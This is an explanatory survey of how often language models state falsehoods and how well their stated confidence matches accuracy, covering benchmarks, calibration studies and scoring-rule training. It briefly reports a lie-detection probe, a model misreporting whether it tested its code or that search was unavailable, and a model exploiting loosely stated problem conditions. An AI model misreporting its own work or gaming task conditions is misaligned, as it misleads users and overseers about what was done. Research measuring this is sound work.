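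Even a very good lie detector can raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced an earlier lie-detecting probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on lies the model told while playing a role. The AUROC was 0.963, and at a setting that raised a false alarm on 1% of ordinary answers, the probe caught 86.7% of the lies. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, the probe would catch about 87 of the 100 lies in 100,000 answers and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. The probe could still help choose which answers to check, but it would not be enough on its own to decide which ones to block.

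## How often current models state falsehoods

The usefulness of a lie detector depends on how often models state falsehoods. The measured rate varies with what people ask, whether the model can look things up, and how the tester counts errors. On one current test, the same model has an error rate of either 12% or 57%, depending on which total the errors are divided by.

### Three thousand hard questions

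That test is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, made by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 3,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. Models must answer without a search tool or supplied documents.

The company built the original version with a program based on GPT-5, which drew questions from authoritative publications (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The program then rewrote or dropped questions that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The prompt tells the model being tested to admit when it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

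A second model grades each reply. One question asked for the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" is an abstention. If a model gets c of N questions right and i wrong, then

accuracy = c / N

net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

hallucination rate = i / (N − c)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model answered falsely instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer.

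Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so Fable must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, which for Fable is 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. The same calculation gives 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader in November 2025, while Artificial Analysis reported 48%.

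Of Fable's answers that were simply right or wrong, about 13% were wrong, so the 57% rate does not mean that most of its answers are false. The error rate on everyday questions may differ even from 13%, because the company chose questions that only an expert would be expected to answer.

### Why the most accurate model does not abstain best

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it answered at most about 4% of the questions wrongly. Its net score is no higher than 64, the third-highest score. With so few wrong answers, its accuracy must have been about 66% or lower, and it must have abstained or answered only partially on roughly a third of the questions or more. It states fewer falsehoods than Fable but also gives fewer right answers.

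One reason for the difference is that the net score favors answering whenever confidence is above 50%. A model that followed this rule would still give many wrong answers, because some of its guesses at 60% confidence would be wrong. Carbon's results resemble those of a model that answers only when its confidence is much higher.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable learned the answers to 30 questions on which it had abstained, it would state no more falsehoods than before. But the share of questions it didn't answer correctly would fall from 21% to 20%, while its wrong answers would stay at 12%, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall intelligence index and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so this improvement would slightly lower Fable's index.

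A mechanism inside the models may also cause some false answers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name suppressed the default refusal to answer even when the model lacked the particular fact. A model trained on more material about a subject will recognise more names, so it may have more chances to make this mistake. Nobody has tested whether this explains results on AA-Omniscience.

### What changed in a year

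When the company launched the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The table compares some of those models with Fable. The figures for wrong answers, and the net scores of the last three models, are derived from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1, 2026) | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 |
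| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 |

The two versions are not directly comparable. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis halved the number of questions. It removed the 600 it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so easier questions can't explain why the best accuracy doubled. It is harder to predict how the change affects hallucination rates.

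Fable's hallucination rate is no lower than Claude 4.1 Opus's. As far as the two sets can be compared, wrong answers fell from 31% to 12% because Fable could answer more questions correctly, not because it abstained more readily when it couldn't. Other developers have made progress on abstention, since the lowest hallucination rate of any model has fallen from 26% in 2025 to 4% now.

Claude 4.5 Haiku's result shows a weakness of the net score. The model gave fewer wrong answers than the other 2025 models in the table, but so few correct ones that it scored below zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model which never answered would have scored zero and come fourth. They suggest halving the penalty for errors, though guessing would then raise a model's expected score whenever its confidence was above about 33%, instead of 50%.

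The ranking also depended on the subject. In 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so a model could do much worse on, say, Indonesian law.

### Percentages from the laboratories

Developers' own figures are usually far lower. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that about three hours after the first copy, the rates had changed to 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol. By the next evening they were back at 4.2% and 12.2%. The reduction from Sol to Astra was 66% in the first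 version and 79% in the second.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That is reasonable, but a variation of that size is as large as Astra's entire rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that OpenAI's technical documentation gave barely any details of the test, not even the number of items.

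OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a factuality test that uses conversations in which users of earlier models reported an error. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. It expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use.

Testing models on conversations in which an older model made errors favours new models. If the older model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, a test built from those 50 contains only its failures. A new model that also got 50 of the 1,000 wrong, but different ones, would look much better on this test. The test can therefore show whether OpenAI has fixed known errors, but it is a poor way to estimate how many errors remain overall.

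Results also depend on whether the tester counts claims or whole answers. Aigazine, a news site, gives both figures for three earlier OpenAI models:

| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two columns are compatible because an answer contains many claims. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with seven or eight claims has about a 6% chance of containing at least one falsehood, and a report with 200 claims has about an 80% chance. A developer could therefore accurately report the same model's error rate as 0.8% or 80%, depending on whether it counts claims or answers and how long the answers are.

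Some announcements give only a relative improvement. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer in conversations that users had flagged. Halving an error rate could mean going from 20% to 10% or from 1% to 0.5%, so these figures don't show how often GPT-5.5 Instant still makes false claims.

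### Supplied documents and search

Models make far fewer errors when they work from a supplied text. The company Vectara tests how often models add unsupported information when summarising a text. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals*, a blog post on the 2025 results, gives a rate of about 1.4% for GPT-5 at high effort and 0.6% for the best model, AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5, also at high effort, answered about 49% of the questions wrongly. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the supplied text can't account for the whole gap.

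*What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The study used SQuAD, a collection of questions about encyclopaedia passages, to test both finding the answer in a passage and answering freely. The free version was among the riskiest of its 16 test settings. The risk of error rose steeply with question length for free answers, but stayed low at every length when the task was to find the answer in a passage.

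Vectara's test measures faithfulness to the source, so a summary that repeats a false statement in the source counts as perfect. Search has a similar problem, since the model may retrieve a page that is wrong or out of date. Search also helps only if the model looks for the right thing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the Artificial Analysis post that launched the test of that name, gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in software usually means Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and base its answer on irrelevant pages. Knowledge stored in the model is therefore still useful when search is available.

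Searches can also fail, and a model then has to tell the user. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol tasks that normally require a search, but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum effort, Sol failed to mention in its final message that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, Sol was four times as likely as Astra to misreport things such as whether it had tested its work. Question-and-answer tests about the world cannot detect these falsehoods, because they concern the model's own actions.

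### Long professional documents

Artificial Analysis runs a test with the legal AI company Harvey in which models read case files and write long legal documents, such as memos and summaries of depositions. The test has 120 tasks, and three AI judges mark each document against a list of 44 to 90 requirements. In version 1.1, a single serious hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, however many requirements the document meets. The companies made this change after lawyers in Harvey's studies often chose between two otherwise thorough documents based on hallucinations.

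One model flags statements that seem to contradict the case file, claim it says something it doesn't, or have no basis in it. A second model then tries to rule out each flagged error, and only those it can't rule out are counted. This reduces false alarms but may also miss some real errors.

The check does not cover citations of statutes and case law, so a memo could cite a made-up court decision and still pass. The score measures how faithfully a model handles a client's documents, and a lawyer would still have to look up every authority. Both kinds of error matter to a court, but access to the case file prevents only errors about the documents.

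### Which questions are risky

Watson and colleagues also studied how the wording of a question affects the risk of a wrong answer. They took 369,837 questions from 13 collections, had a model produce six paraphrases of each, and put them all to GPT-4o. A question was "safe" if none of the six answers was wrong, "borderline" if one to three were, and "risky" if four or more were. The table shows how each feature of a question changed its odds of being in a riskier group, with the other features held constant.

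| Feature of the question | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lacks specificity | 2.38 |
| Has complex, nested clauses | 1.76 |
| Contains negation | 1.36 |
| Includes excessive detail | 1.28 |
| Uses words like "it" that refer back to something | 1.24 |
| Uses rare words | 1.10 |
| Makes its purpose clear | 0.85 |
| Is answerable | 0.33 |

If a question had a 20% chance of being borderline or risky, a vague version would have about a 37% chance and an answerable version about an 8% chance. These are correlations, and Watson and colleagues caution against treating answerability as a cause, because answerable and unanswerable questions differed too much in other ways for a fair comparison. The evidence is better for specificity and clause structure, because they could compare otherwise similar questions.

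Some of the errors recorded on vague questions may come from how answers are marked. A vague question can have several good answers, but the collections usually list only one or a few, so a reasonable reply may be marked wrong. Either way, a user who specifies the country and year is more likely to get the answer they wanted.

Kalai and colleagues' theory concerns facts that are rare in the training data, so the weak effect of rare words does not contradict it. For example, "When was my neighbour born?" contains only common words, but its answer may appear nowhere in that data. AA-Omniscience largely removes vagueness, so its results mainly reflect gaps in models' knowledge and how the models respond to those gaps.

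### Size and knowledge

Larger models recall more facts. Among models whose size is public, Jackson and colleagues found a clear relationship between accuracy and the number of parameters. This makes sense, since a model has to store any fact it can't work out from a pattern. Extra reasoning helps much less. Fable's accuracy is 77% at high reasoning effort, 78% at the next setting and 79% at the maximum.

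Size did not have the same effect on abstention. In 2025 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, because its hallucination rate was only 51%. LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on v1.1, at 8%. A small model can abstain well on hard questions partly because it can answer so few of them correctly that declining nearly all of them is a good policy. Abstaining well is harder for a large model, which has to separate the many questions it can answer correctly from the few it can't.

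As in the test with invented microbes, the architecture can't explain such differences, since Llama and GPT-5, whose rate was 81%, are both transformers.

### More knowledge or more abstention

The share of questions that a model answers wrongly is the product of two things:

share wrong = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Learning more facts reduces the first factor, and abstaining more often reduces the second. The table applies each remedy to Fable's results. In the second row, Fable learns half of the answers it lacked. In the third, it learns no new answers, but its hallucination rate is the same as Carbon's.

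| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 now | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |
| Half the missing answers learned | 89.5% | 6% | 4.5% | 83.5 |
| Hallucination rate of 4% | 79% | 0.8% | 20.2% | 78.2 |

More knowledge gives a higher net score than abstention, but abstention removes far more falsehoods. Fable's accuracy would have to reach about 98.5% for knowledge alone to reduce its wrong answers to 0.8%.

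The third row is optimistic because it assumes that Fable could abstain on wrong answers without losing any right ones. In practice, a model that abstains more will sometimes decline a question it would have answered correctly. For GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, this loss was modest, since its score when forbidden to abstain implies that it would have answered only about one in eleven of the declined questions correctly. The loss could be larger for Fable, which can answer many more of the questions correctly.

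Each remedy also fails in some cases. More knowledge doesn't help with a birthday that nobody has published. A nurse who asks for the maximum dose of a drug needs the number, so a model that abstains only sends the nurse to look elsewhere. A model with access to a reliable reference work serves the nurse better than one that has only learned to be cautious.

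## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model that isn't sure of a drug's maximum dose can give a figure with a stated confidence of 60%, instead of guessing or abstaining. A nurse can then decide whether to look up the dose. This helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

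Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can use them to measure its confidence. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, but poorly for free text, where an answer's probability is split among its different wordings. Many companies also withhold token probabilities from their customers.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number can be done with any model and takes only one reply. But the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and ordinary training does little to make it match the model's accuracy.

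A tester can also put the same question many times and see how far the answers agree. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar turned this into a measure called semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Their method samples several answers, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and adds up the probability of each group. Then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g)

where P(g) is the probability of group g. Suppose a model answers the Australia question ten times, giving Canberra eight times in various wordings and Sydney twice. If each answer counts equally, the entropy is 0.72 bits. If ten requests for an obscure birthday produce ten different dates, it is 3.3 bits, and if all ten answers mean the same thing, it is zero.

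Semantic entropy estimated from ten answers cannot exceed 3.3 bits, even if the model is guessing evenly among 365 dates and so has 8.5 bits of uncertainty. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), which classifies methods of this kind, reports that common estimates of semantic entropy are too low. The measure also misses consistent errors, because a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time and score zero.

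Entropy isn't a probability, so it isn't directly comparable with accuracy. The share of answers in the largest group can serve as the measure of confidence instead. In the Australia example, this is 80% for Canberra.

### Good calibration before post-training, worse after it

Early results for transformers were mixed. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) found that BERT and RoBERTa were well calibrated on three classification tasks when the test text resembled the training text. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 assigned to their answers were a poor guide to whether those answers were correct.

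Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own proposed answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as the confidence, which also worked fairly well. They also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. These predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there.

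A calibration plot groups answers by confidence and shows the accuracy of each group, so a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) plotted token probabilities on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model was well calibrated and that training on human feedback made its calibration worse.

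Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the documentation of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why pretraining produces calibration that nobody trained for. Like Kalai and colleagues, they argue that pretraining should find any simple adjustment that lowers cross-entropy, but they apply this to the meaning of an answer, counting all its wordings together. If a base model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time, it has to lower that share from the first token to correct this, which requires some estimate of what it will answer before it has written anything.

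This predicts that base models will be well calibrated when they answer directly. It makes no such prediction for models after reinforcement learning or when they write a chain of thought. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on trivia and maths questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on preferences was not.

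Chains of thought made base models underconfident on school maths problems, because the models' most common answer was almost always right but appeared in well under 100% of the samples.

A right-or-wrong reward makes agreement among a model's replies an unreliable measure of confidence. Suppose a model's best guess is right 60% of the time and its second guess 40%. If it gives the best guess in 60% of its replies and the second guess in the rest, it earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points on average. If it always gives the best guess, it earns 0.6. Training therefore pushes it towards unanimous answers that are right only 60% of the time. *SanSi* (2026) describes this as a reward that "trains the answer, not the probability". Preference training has a similar effect and can turn a 60% majority into 98%.

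The conversation format also contributes to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The paper's remedy needs no retraining because it changes only how the tester asks for the model's confidence.

### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

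Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested the stated confidence of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. Across six sets of questions, the models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

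Logic puzzles and science trivia differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test that varies the difficulty but keeps the task the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables give the true probability that any guess is within that range.

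| Margin allowed | Mean confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Stated confidence moved in the right direction, but by only 46 percentage points when the true probability moved by 82. People show the same pattern. The simplest explanation Michael and colleagues consider is that confidence is a noisy signal that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. If so, how overconfident a model looks depends heavily on how hard the test is.

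The five models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six ordinary chat models. Their guesses were only slightly more likely to be right, at 54.2% on average against 52.8%, but their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 against 0.150. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability of being right was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Claude Haiku 3 was on average 80% confident in guesses that had a 53% chance of being right.

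Training for reasoning may not explain the whole gap, since some of the chat models were small and old. The models may also have learned the life tables in training, in which case they would do better on LifeEval than on questions for which nobody has published the odds.

### Equal accuracy, unequal calibration

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models three times each on ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions are spatial puzzles, a quarter need exact arithmetic, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest have practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875. The table shows some of the results.

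| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is weak, because its Brier score equals that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places and the gap in ECE is no larger than the variation between runs. Other models give clearer evidence that accuracy and calibration can differ. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 differ by about two points in accuracy, yet Opus 4.5 has twice the ECE. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 69% of the questions correctly but had a worse Brier score than random guessing with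 confidence set to the chance of being right. Four other models also scored worse than that baseline.

Two models beat the human tester by only 0.002, again less than the variation between runs. The tester, a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, got fewer answers right than either model but had the lowest ECE of all. The models' lead therefore comes from more correct answers rather than better calibration.

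### Forecasting success on open conjectures

LifeEval suggests that overconfidence should be greatest on the hardest tasks, and few tasks are harder than open problems in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces. The model had to choose problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. It then worked on them for about three weeks, until September 1, using web search, numerical computation and parallel copies of itself. The proof assistant Lean checked the resulting proofs, though some assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet contain.

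The researchers excluded 13 problems. Eight had already been solved when the model made its forecasts, and three were not clear true-or-false questions. The model had answered the other two only by exploiting the researchers' failure to state some conditions. On the remaining 87, the mean forecast was 61.7%, or about 54 solutions. The model solved 9, or 10.3%.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Solved |
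|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

These forecasts were less accurate than giving every conjecture a 50% chance of being solved. Their Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50% and about 0.09 for a constant forecast of 10%. They were of some use for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures with a forecast of 75% or more, while a random selection of 17 would have included fewer than 2 solved conjectures on average.

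High forecasts often reflected a mathematical structure that the model could exploit. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model also tended to mistake a plausible reduction of the problem for a proof. For example, it reduced the conjecture with the 90% forecast to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes. A standard formula gives a range of about 0.52 to 0.91, which is too narrow because several of the solved problems shared one proof idea. The amount of effort was also not fixed in advance, and a longer attempt might have solved more problems.

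The model chose the problems, so the study cannot show how overconfident the model is about mathematics in general. Selecting problems by a noisy estimate favours problems whose estimates are too high. If thousands of conjectures each have a 10% chance of being solved, the few that the model happens to rate at 60% will fill the list. The request for exactly 100 problems may have made this worse, because a model that could find only 20 good candidates would still have had to fill 80 places. Nobody knows whether its forecasts of 5% or 20% would have been more accurate. The narrow range of forecasts also probably made ranking harder, and the model might do better at separating hopeless problems from promising ones.

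### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Anyone with enough past results can convert a model's stated confidence into one that better matches its accuracy. On the conjectures, a forecast between 80% and 89% would become about 38%. *BAS* (2026) did this for five models on SimpleQA by fitting a curve that never reverses the order of two confidences. Expected calibration error (ECE) typically fell from between 0.6 and 0.9 to a few hundredths.

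This kind of correction rescales stated confidence without adding information about which answers are wrong. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) applied one to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on edited news headlines that people had rated for humour, using 1,000 labelled examples. ECE fell from 0.329 to 0.031, but the Brier score fell only from 0.337 to 0.235. Always stating 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 regardless of how many answers are correct, so the corrected confidence scores were well calibrated but nearly uninformative.

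### A reward for the true probability

Training can aim at both. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q. Under a squared-error penalty, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is smallest when q = p, so the best number to state is the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.40 for stating 100%. Using the plain gap between confidence and outcome as the penalty would encourage exaggeration, because the same answer would average 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so that rule is not proper.

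Used alone, the squared penalty has a loophole. A model can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% and pay nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a correct answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states the true probability p that its answer is right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer that is more likely to be right therefore always gets a higher expected reward, and deliberate nonsense gets zero. Not every proper scoring rule has this effect. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated as 50%, would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than nonsense would get.

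Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack evidence. They then tested it on six other sets of trivia, maths, science and common-sense questions.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
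|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The squared penalty barely reduced accuracy. With the ordinary reward, the trained model's stated confidence could not be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its calibration on the other sets was worse than the base model's. Prompting improved calibration far less than training with the squared penalty did. When the researchers told the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty first, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

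Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated when they measured how often a model gives each answer. Damani and colleagues instead asked the base model to state its confidence as a number, which gave the ECE of 0.53. Both results can hold because a base model's answers can vary in proportion to its uncertainty even though it has never learned to report that uncertainty in words.

### How far the training carries over

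An expected calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is an improvement, but answers given with 80% confidence could easily be right only 60% of the time. On these questions, the trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, before training, three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, including the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, so a model that almost never states 20% gets almost no chance to learn when 20% is right. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the squared penalty, its ECE fell but its AUROC on the training problems did not rise. The model's accuracy was 39% lower on a harder set of maths problems than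 on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 10% lower.

To remedy this, they fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidences before reinforcement learning begins. They draw 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The average target is still 60%, but the model also learns to separate good answers from bad ones. Adding this step lowered ECE after training from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions, which the training had not covered. Four other training methods also improved with this step, and all five ended with an ECE of 0.17 to 0.19 on the general questions.

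Some methods of improving calibration make a model perform worse. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) cut the calibration error of a preference-trained model from 0.195 to 0.024, but a model trained on calibration error alone drifted towards random guessing, ending up almost perfectly calibrated with an accuracy of 25%. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), one method lowered a model's average score on five tests of general language ability by 21 points when the training data came from a different domain than the test.

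A trained confidence estimate may also reflect how hard a question usually is rather than whether the particular model knows the answer. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, using versions of the same models saved at different points in pretraining. Confidence scores copied from an earlier version predicted which questions a later version answered correctly with an AUROC above 0.8, although they contained no information about the later version. The researchers therefore selected questions that one version answered correctly and another did not. When they measured confidence by agreement among a model's answers, the version that was right had the higher confidence in 63% to 68% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Estimators trained directly on the later versions reached 67% to 75%, but most of their advantage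 over those trained on earlier versions disappeared on biomedical questions.

### Architecture or training

The overconfidence of chat models seems to come mainly from training. It appears or grows during post-training, which doesn't change the architecture, and different training can remove much of it from the same network. *BaseCal* (2026) also reports that post-training doesn't destroy the information a model needs for good calibration. In Olmo 2 7B, a simple linear mapping from the post-trained model's internal state to that of its base version was enough to recover good calibration, whether the model had gone through fine-tuning only, preference training or reinforcement learning. The method in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) improved calibration in both Llama and Qwen, so the remedy isn't limited to one family of models.

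None of these studies replaced attention while keeping the training data the same, so architecture could still have a smaller effect. But the explanation by Nakkiran and colleagues doesn't involve attention, and it implies that a state-space model trained to predict text should be about as well calibrated as a transformer.

A model that must estimate its chances of solving a long problem before starting cannot yet know how the work will turn out, and finding out may take as much effort as solving the problem. No change of training or architecture would remove this difficulty. Mathematicians face it too, and some have spent years on conjectures they expected to prove.

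## Whether models can match expert judgement where there is no answer key

Calibration studies rely on answer keys. A question such as "Which of these two research plans is better?" has none, so testers can only compare a model's choice with those of experienced people. What the resulting score means depends on how often those people agree with each other.

### What agreement between people allows a test to show

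Suppose experts share a standard but apply it imperfectly, so that each independently picks the better of two plans with probability a. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If an expert picks the better plan with probability a, a model that always picked the better plan would agree with that expert with probability a, because they would disagree only when the expert was wrong.

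| How often two experts agree | Score of a perfect model against one expert |
|---|---|
| 53% | 62% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 77% | 87% |

A model can therefore score higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other. But when experts agree only 53% of the time, even a perfect model scores 62%, and a small test could hardly distinguish it from random guessing. The formula also assumes that one plan really is better. If the experts want different things from research, there may be no shared standard for a model to learn.

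### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. This took about ten minutes per proposal.

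Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the pair that researcher had not talked to, since partners might agree only because one had persuaded the other.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

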